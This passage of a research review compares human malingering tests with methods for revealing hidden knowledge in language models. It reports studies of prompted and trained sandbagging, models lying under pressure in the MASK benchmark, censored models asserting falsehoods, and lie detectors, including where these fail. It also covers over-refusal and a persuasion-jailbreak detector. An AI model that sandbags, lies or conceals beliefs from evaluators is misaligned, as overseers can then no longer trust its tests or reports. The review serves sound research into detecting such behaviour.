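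The output scores are therefore the fairest comparison for a probe. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe found the right value in the final layer on 74% of the trials that a model got wrong, and describes the information as "present but not used". Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, give an example of why this doesn't show that the model lost information on the way to its output. Suppose a model chooses between A and B. Its score for A is always 0, and its score for B is −1 when B is right and −2 when A is right. The model always answers A, and a probe could find the right answer on every trial the model gets wrong, but so could anyone who looked at the model's score for B.

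They tried the fair comparison on a late version of Pythia-1.4B, a small research model. On 193 errors, a classifier trained on the final internal state did no better than one trained on the output scores. The classifiers had only 20 training examples per answer and were wrong most of the time, so the comparison could have missed a real difference.

### Facts that a model never states

An open question has many possible answers, unlike a yes/no question, and a model may never produce the one it ranks best. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took pairs of one right and one wrong answer to a question, and measured the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. This resembles an AUC for a single question. They call knowledge hidden if scores from the model's internal states favor the right answer in more pairs than any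 score from its output probabilities does.

One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 9B usually answered "BMW". Pairing each of the two right answers (Volvo and Volvo Buses) with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model was more likely to generate the right answer than the wrong one in three of them. When it was asked whether each answer was true, its probability of "True" was higher for the right answer in five pairs. A probe scored the right answer higher in all eight.

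Across about 1,700 questions and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best output score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe put the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when the definition also required a generation probability below 1%.

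Unlike the output scores, the probe had the advantage of training on about 2,000 labelled questions of the same kinds. It was also at a disadvantage, because its positive training examples were right answers that the model had given as its first choice. A probe that had merely learned to prefer likely answers would have given low ranks to right answers that the model never generated. Those never-generated answers came from a database, though, while the wrong answers came from the model, so a difference in style may have helped the probe. Adding wrong answers from the database would test this.

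Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 generated answers raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the 1,000.

Later work has given mixed support. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) tested language models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that a linear model trained on their internal states, with a few dozen labelled examples, often estimated economic statistics better than their written answers did. But *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) found that adding internal states to a strong set of output measures raised the AUC by only 0.002 to 0.06. Error detection compares answers to different questions, so the difficulty of a question is already a good predictor of whether its answer is wrong. Gekhman and colleagues instead compared answers to the same question, so difficulty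 could not help their probe.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) also found that internal states improved predictions of whether an answer was right by about three percentage points or less, beyond what the prompt revealed. It argues that we shouldn't expect more, because whether an answer is right depends on the world, and a model need not represent it anywhere. But some internal state must encode whether to refuse, since the model makes that decision itself.

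### Harmfulness and refusal

A model may represent whether a request is harmful in a different state from the one that represents its decision to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared a model's states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the prompt, which comes after a marker that closes the user's turn. They looked at requests that the model had handled wrongly. For harmful requests that the model answered, the states at the end of the request were close to those for other harmful requests, but the states at the end of the prompt were close to those for harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern.

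Each point gave a direction in activation space, one from harmless to harmful and the other from answering to refusing. Steering along either direction made the model refuse a harmless request. To tell the directions apart, Zhao and colleagues added a question to the request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request to make a cake, steering towards harmfulness changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering towards refusal generally left it at "No".

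A reader of the researchers' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" is not refusing, because refusing means declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly makes the model produce words it uses to refuse, including "No". This weakens the cake example, since a push towards the word "No" could hide a change in the judgment of harm. A request to make a bomb is a better test, because there the correct answer is "Certainly". According to Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, steering towards refusal changed this answer to "No", the answer for a harmless request, whereas a direction that represented harm should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

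The slides also report that the two directions are nearly at right angles in Llama 2, with a cosine of about 0.1 (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). That alone would not make them independent, because Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, showed that changing a model along one direction can alter the effect of another at right angles to it. They also found several separate directions that control refusal.

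*HARC* (2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of models, and in Llama 3.1 8B they differ most in the late layers. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that a model represented the harmless requests it wrongly refused among those it did not refuse. So a model's refusals may understate what it can discriminate, as Gondil's results also suggested.

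Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness direction to build a detector for unsafe requests. It flagged 75% of prompts that used persuasion to get harmful answers out of Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model, flagged 17.8%. All of these prompts were harmful, so 75% is a hit rate and could reflect a low criterion. But the detector also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, where a low criterion would have caused false alarms.

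### From decoding to knowing

All these results rely on probes or on directions that researchers found with labelled examples. Decoding something with a probe does not by itself show that the model "knows" it, because the probe is trained on the correct answers and may have learned the task itself. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control in which researchers give words random labels and train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe learns those labels too, it is probably memorising words. It also matters how easily a probe can extract the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes information that is merely present from information that a simple linear classifier can extract, and some researchers also measure how much training data the classifier needs.

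Another control measures how well the task can be done without the model. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that used only word frequencies reached a d' of 1.73 on the chats, higher than the median probe. A probe on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, reached 1.48. The probes therefore showed that the cues were in the text and remained inside the model, but not that the model had worked out who wrote it. The logic problems provide better evidence that the model computed a judgment. Word overlap between premises and conclusion gave an AUC of only 0.76, while the probe's AUC rose from at most 0.60 in the first layers to about 0.95 halfway through the model.

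A model may not use information it has computed when it answers. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that a probe could identify speech sounds from the upper layers of a speech model, although those sounds accounted for a negligible part of what the layers contained. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a probe detected errors equally well whether or not Qwen3-4B reasoned at length first, but the model's accuracy on the same problems fell from 29.1% to 12.8% when it did.

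Researchers can test whether a model uses some information by removing it and checking whether the answers change. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this with a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They split the model's internal states into 16,384 features and ranked them by how strongly the probe relied on them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Removing features on both lists changed up to 27% of the model's true/false answers. Removing an equal number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

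The difference was smaller when they chose the features using one half of the statements and tested them on the other (12% against 8.5%). Of the answers that changed, 86 switched from "true" to "false" and four from "false" to "true". Either removing evidence for "true" from every statement or shifting the criterion would produce this imbalance. To find out whether the features help the model discriminate, a researcher would have to compare d' before and after removing them.

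A probe's labels may also match some property other than the intended one. When Villuri and colleagues hid the premises of the logic problems and trained the probe on the conclusions alone, the AUC was still 0.82, so many invalid conclusions must have looked implausible by themselves. When the invalid conclusions used the same words as the valid ones with the roles swapped, the AUC fell to 0.59 without the premises and stayed at 0.92 with them. They also found that if a program marks open-ended writing right or wrong by matching keywords, a probe can score well by detecting features of the wording, such as length. With more careful marking, ten visible features of the answers predicted correctness better than the internal states of a 4-billion-parameter model did.

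The best protection is a test in which the unwanted property carries no information. Villuri and colleagues built one in which each question described an ant moving around a grid and then stated where it ended up. Every false position was the true end of another ant's path, so the positions alone gave an AUC of exactly 0.50. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" to all of these questions too. On paths of two or three steps, its output scores had an AUC of 0.59 and a probe had an AUC of 0.70. On paths of four to six steps, the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.58, which suggests that the model had hardly worked out the answer for these longer paths.

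## Can the method reveal knowledge hidden on purpose?

Signal detection theory assumes that the observer compares the evidence with one criterion and reports the result. An observer who wants to hide knowledge may still follow this rule but raise the criterion. Participant A in the face test had a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion. If A called a face old only when the evidence was at least 1.5 standard deviations above the midpoint, the hit rate would fall from 84% to 31% and the false-alarm rate from 16% to 0.6%, but d' would still be 2. The calculation fails only when A is so reluctant to call a face old that both rates reach zero. The log-linear correction would then give a d' of 0, as if A remembered nothing.

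A could also break the rule by falsifying answers. Suppose A judges each face as before but reverses a random share r of the answers. Then:

new hit rate = (1 − r) × honest hit rate + r × (1 − honest hit rate)

The false-alarm rate changes in the same way. If r is 0.3, the hit rate becomes 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.16, or 0.64, and the false-alarm rate becomes 0.36. The calculated d' drops from 2.0 to 0.7, although A remembers the faces as well as before.

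| What A does | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Raises the criterion to 1.5 | 31% | 0.6% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Says "no" to 30% of the faces that seem old | 59% | 11% | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Reverses 30% of all answers | 64% | 36% | 0.7 | 0 |
| Reverses half of all answers | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Reverses every answer | 16% | 84% | −2.0 | 0 |

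If A reverses 30% of the answers, the resulting rates match those of an honest person with a d' of 0.7, and if A reverses half, they match those of someone who remembers nothing and guesses. More trials of the same kind would not distinguish A from either of them. But if A reverses more than half, d' becomes negative, and over enough trials neither a weak memory nor guessing can explain that.

### Feigned memory loss

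Malingering is faking an impairment for gain. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) cites an estimate that malingering by adult disability claimants cost Social Security $20 billion in 2011. Psychologists often use forced-choice tests to detect malingering. These tests need no criterion for saying "yes", so anyone who wants to seem impaired has to give wrong answers.

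*A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* describes a common example, the Test of Memory Malingering. The examinee looks at 50 line drawings, then sees each one next to a new drawing and picks the one that was in the set. Someone with no memory of the drawings would get about 25 right. The chance of getting 17 or fewer right by guessing is 0.016 (the number of ways to get 0 to 17 items right, divided by the 2⁵⁰ possible sets of right and wrong answers). Someone who remembered every drawing would have to pick the wrong one at least 33 times to score that low.

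Such a score therefore suggests that the person recognised the right drawings and avoided them. Someone who misunderstood the task and kept picking the new drawing would also score below chance, but the examiner says after each answer whether it was right, so this mistake should not last long.

People can malinger without scoring significantly below chance, although *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* calls such a score the "sine qua non" of malingering. In *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) summarise laboratory studies in which researchers told people to feign an impairment. Only 40% to 60% of the feigners scored below chance, while the tests cleared about 95% of genuine performers. About 40% of the feigners said they had chosen wrong answers. Another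 45% to 50% had guessed how the test worked and mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were answering at random.

Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence that someone is not feigning. Suppose 300 of 1,000 examinees are feigning, and the test flags half of them and 5% of the others. It flags 185 people, of whom 81% are feigning. Of the 815 who pass, 18% are feigning, compared with 30% of all examinees.

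The laboratory rates may not apply to real cases, because people with money at stake may come better prepared. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* reports that 48% of US lawyers think they should tell clients about psychological tests. It also warns that an examinee who notices how easy the task is may perform normally.

The choice of test also affects how often people score below chance. In *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests*, Greve, Binder and Bianchini (2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people whom a forensic practice had examined. Below-chance scores were less common on the Test of Memory Malingering than on the other two tests. On those two, the sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores. Using several tests caught more people than using one, but each extra test also gives an honest person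 another chance to score low by bad luck.

Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, propose accepting weaker evidence by raising the significance level for a below-chance score from 0.05 to 0.20. On a 50-item test, this would raise the cut-off from 18 right answers to 21 and flag 16% of people who guessed every answer. But the test is so easy that few genuine patients need to guess throughout.

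For the same reason, the usual cut-off on the Test of Memory Malingering is far above chance. According to *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia*, patients with real brain disorders do quite well on it, so a score below 45 suggests feigning. That inference depends on how other patients score, whereas a score of 17 is suspicious regardless. Someone who gets 40 right clearly remembers many of the drawings, and the errors could be deliberate or the result of an unusually severe impairment. The review of brain injury cited above describes scores in this range as ambiguous and reports cases in which a rigid cut-off caused problems.

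### Patterns in the errors

A feigner who mixes right and wrong answers can match a guesser's total score, but the order of right and wrong answers may still differ from a guesser's. People who try to produce a random sequence of two options switch between them about 60% of the time, compared with 50% in a truly random sequence. This adds only about two switches in a 24-item test, or one standard deviation, but about ten in a 100-item test, or two standard deviations.

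Orthey and colleagues tested this on 73 people who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and who all said they had mixed their answers. On each of 100 trials, they saw a red rectangle and a green one and had to pick the green one. In the standard version, the number of right answers didn't distinguish them from simulated guessers (AUC 0.53), but the number of switches did to some extent (0.69). If they had all switched 60% of the time, the AUC for switches would have been about 0.92, so many must have switched less than that.

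In another version, the colours were fainter on some trials. A guesser's accuracy should not depend on this, but for 28% of the feigners, accuracy differed significantly between faint and strong colours. The same test flagged 5% of the simulated guessers. Real colour-blind people might have told the rectangles apart by brightness, so these guessers may be a poor stand-in for them.

Evidence other than people's answers can help reveal what they are hiding. *Using behavior and eye-fixations to detect feigned memory impairment* reports that the share of time people spent looking at the new drawings identified 81% of one group of people feigning impairment and wrongly flagged 6.5% of people who were not feigning.

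### Models told to underperform

In AI research, sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. Developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that sandbags on these tests could end up with too few.

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) applied the clinical test to three small language models. Each model answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, once with ordinary instructions and once with an instruction to underperform. The questions had ten options, so guessing would give 10%. None of the 12 combinations of model and subject scored significantly below 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%.

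Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B did score lower (30% instead of 49% in economics, for example), but by choosing options E and F 58% of the time, wherever the right answer was. When the right answer to a physics question was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. The follow-up paper *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) also found a preference for certain positions rather than avoidance of the right answer.

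Qwen and Phi could avoid right answers when given a more specific instruction. Cacioli told them to choose the option least likely to be correct, and Qwen scored 2.4% in economics and Phi 3%. The below-chance test could therefore detect avoidance, but a general instruction to do badly didn't produce any. Larger models may respond differently.

A below-chance score is also weaker evidence of concealment in a language model than in a person. In Laubrock's experiment on authorship, several models ranked human and AI texts in the wrong order even though nobody had told them to hide anything.

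Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for errors in unlikely places instead. They fitted a model from educational testing to the responses of up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks:

P(safe response) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the language model's overall level, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates models above that difficulty from those below it. A model that fails easy items and passes hard ones produces an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary.

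The researchers then told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. This makes a model look safer rather than less able, but the evaluator still sees behaviour that differs from the model's usual behaviour. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary models, the method caught 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only about its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which it was extra cautious only after a trigger phrase. It caught 35% of runs in which models were extra cautious about everything.

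A uniformly cautious run looks much like the ordinary behaviour of a stricter model, just as a raised criterion looks like an honest preference for "no". Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed an earlier estimate of the same model's θ to detect it. Comparing the two estimates caught 84% of the uniform runs, and using both methods caught between 94% and 97% of runs of every kind. The models were following a prompt, and the experiments don't show whether the methods would catch a model trained to evade them.

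### A blinded test

Training can make underperformance much harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which underperformed, and a second team had to find out which ones did. A particular cue in the prompt restored the two models' performance, which confirmed that they still had the ability.

The second team first read the models' responses, tried different prompts and used probes. It identified one of the two underperforming models but suspected all three benign ones, so it classified only one of the five correctly. When it could also train the models, it identified only the other underperforming model and suspected two of the benign ones, so it classified two correctly. Five models are too few to estimate error rates, and the first team had given some of the benign models odd habits to make them look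 suspicious.

One underperforming model was hard to detect because it had learned to answer as a genuinely weaker model would, making similar errors. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of both underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the benign models too. So an improvement after brief training doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability.

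### Beliefs and statements under pressure

A more direct approach is to ask a model about the same fact with and without a reason to answer falsely. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,500 examples in *The MASK Benchmark*. Each example pairs a proposition known to be true or false, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer falsely about it.

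The model also answers a neutral question about the proposition three times. If the proposition is yes/no, it answers two related questions as well. If the answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. They measure accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing the model's statement under pressure with the belief. For example, a model that says the poverty rate was below 5% is honest but wrong if it believes this, and lying if it believes the rate was above 5%.

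Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of examples with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The scoring could explain some of the fall in honesty. Smaller models gave inconsistent neutral answers more often, and MASK never counts a model without a consistent belief as lying. It doesn't count evasive answers as lies either, so a model can improve its score by giving them.

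Another language model did the labelling, and on 150 examples the results agreed with those from manual labels 86.4% of the time. Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o afterwards, in a way meant to remove the pressure, whether its statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases.

Not every case is clearly a lie. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the prompts include requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and to produce disinformation. A model that complies has written something it would otherwise deny, but it may not be trying to deceive the user. Ren and colleagues wrote an intent to mislead into the examples but did not check for it separately.

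The neutral answers are a second measurement that the pressure should not affect, like the reproduced line lengths in the experiments on visual bias. This approach fails if a model also gives false answers to neutral questions, because MASK would record that model as honest but mistaken.

Some models do give false answers to neutral questions. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions about topics politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Over ten answers per question, the smaller model correctly conveyed 26% of the facts on the researchers' list. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to these topics, it conveyed 73%. The training could not have taught it the facts, so the model must already have contained many of those it had failed to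 convey.

The share of facts conveyed is a hit rate, so some of the increase may come from a greater willingness to talk. But reluctance alone would produce silence or refusals, and the original models often asserted falsehoods. These models also identified their own false answers almost as well as an uncensored model did when the researchers presented the answers as another model's.

### Lie detectors on hidden beliefs

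Researchers have also tried to detect lies from a model's internal states or from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested three such detectors on models that lied because a prompt told them to, and on 13 models that they had trained to hide something. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared. The last column is the accuracy that the AUC would allow with the best threshold, assuming bell curves with equal spreads:

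| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUC, trained lies | Possible accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Probe on the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

The probe in the top row did little better than chance on trained lies, but its AUC shows it still partly separated lies from honest answers. Its main fault was the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses. Even with better thresholds, all three detectors would have done much worse on trained lies than on prompted ones.

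A fourth detector, a language model that read the other models' written reasoning, reached 0.82 on trained lies. But the comparison favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

They needed a check like this because a model that has learned to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex. They examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie or hide something, and found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

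### Inability, caution or concealment

Several signs help to separate the possible reasons why an observer fails to show knowledge:

| Reason | Pattern in the answers | Effect of removing the reason to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | Errors mostly on hard items | Little or no improvement |
| Cautious criterion | Few "yes" answers to either signal or noise | Hits and false alarms both rise, and d' stays about the same |
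| Concealment | Errors on easy items, or a score below chance | Right answers appear that the observer could not have guessed |

Indirect questions can also expose concealment. Cooney and colleagues trained one model to treat the user as female but to deny knowing the user's gender. The model replied that it had no information when asked whether the user was male or female, but it used the feminine forms when asked to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery. A model without this information could have produced those forms by luck once, but not consistently over many such questions.

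Answers alone cannot distinguish some cases. A capable observer looks the same as a weaker one if it makes the same errors on the same items, equally often and in every setting. Without a record of how the observer behaves elsewhere, a tester cannot tell extra caution during a test from ordinary caution. If an observer says "no" to everything, its answers are consistent with any d'.

To measure a detector's error rate, researchers need a model that they know is hiding a belief. But as Cooney and colleagues point out, proving that the model holds the belief is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore test detectors only on models whose hidden beliefs show up in at least one setting, and the measured error rates may not apply to a model that hides its beliefs everywhere.
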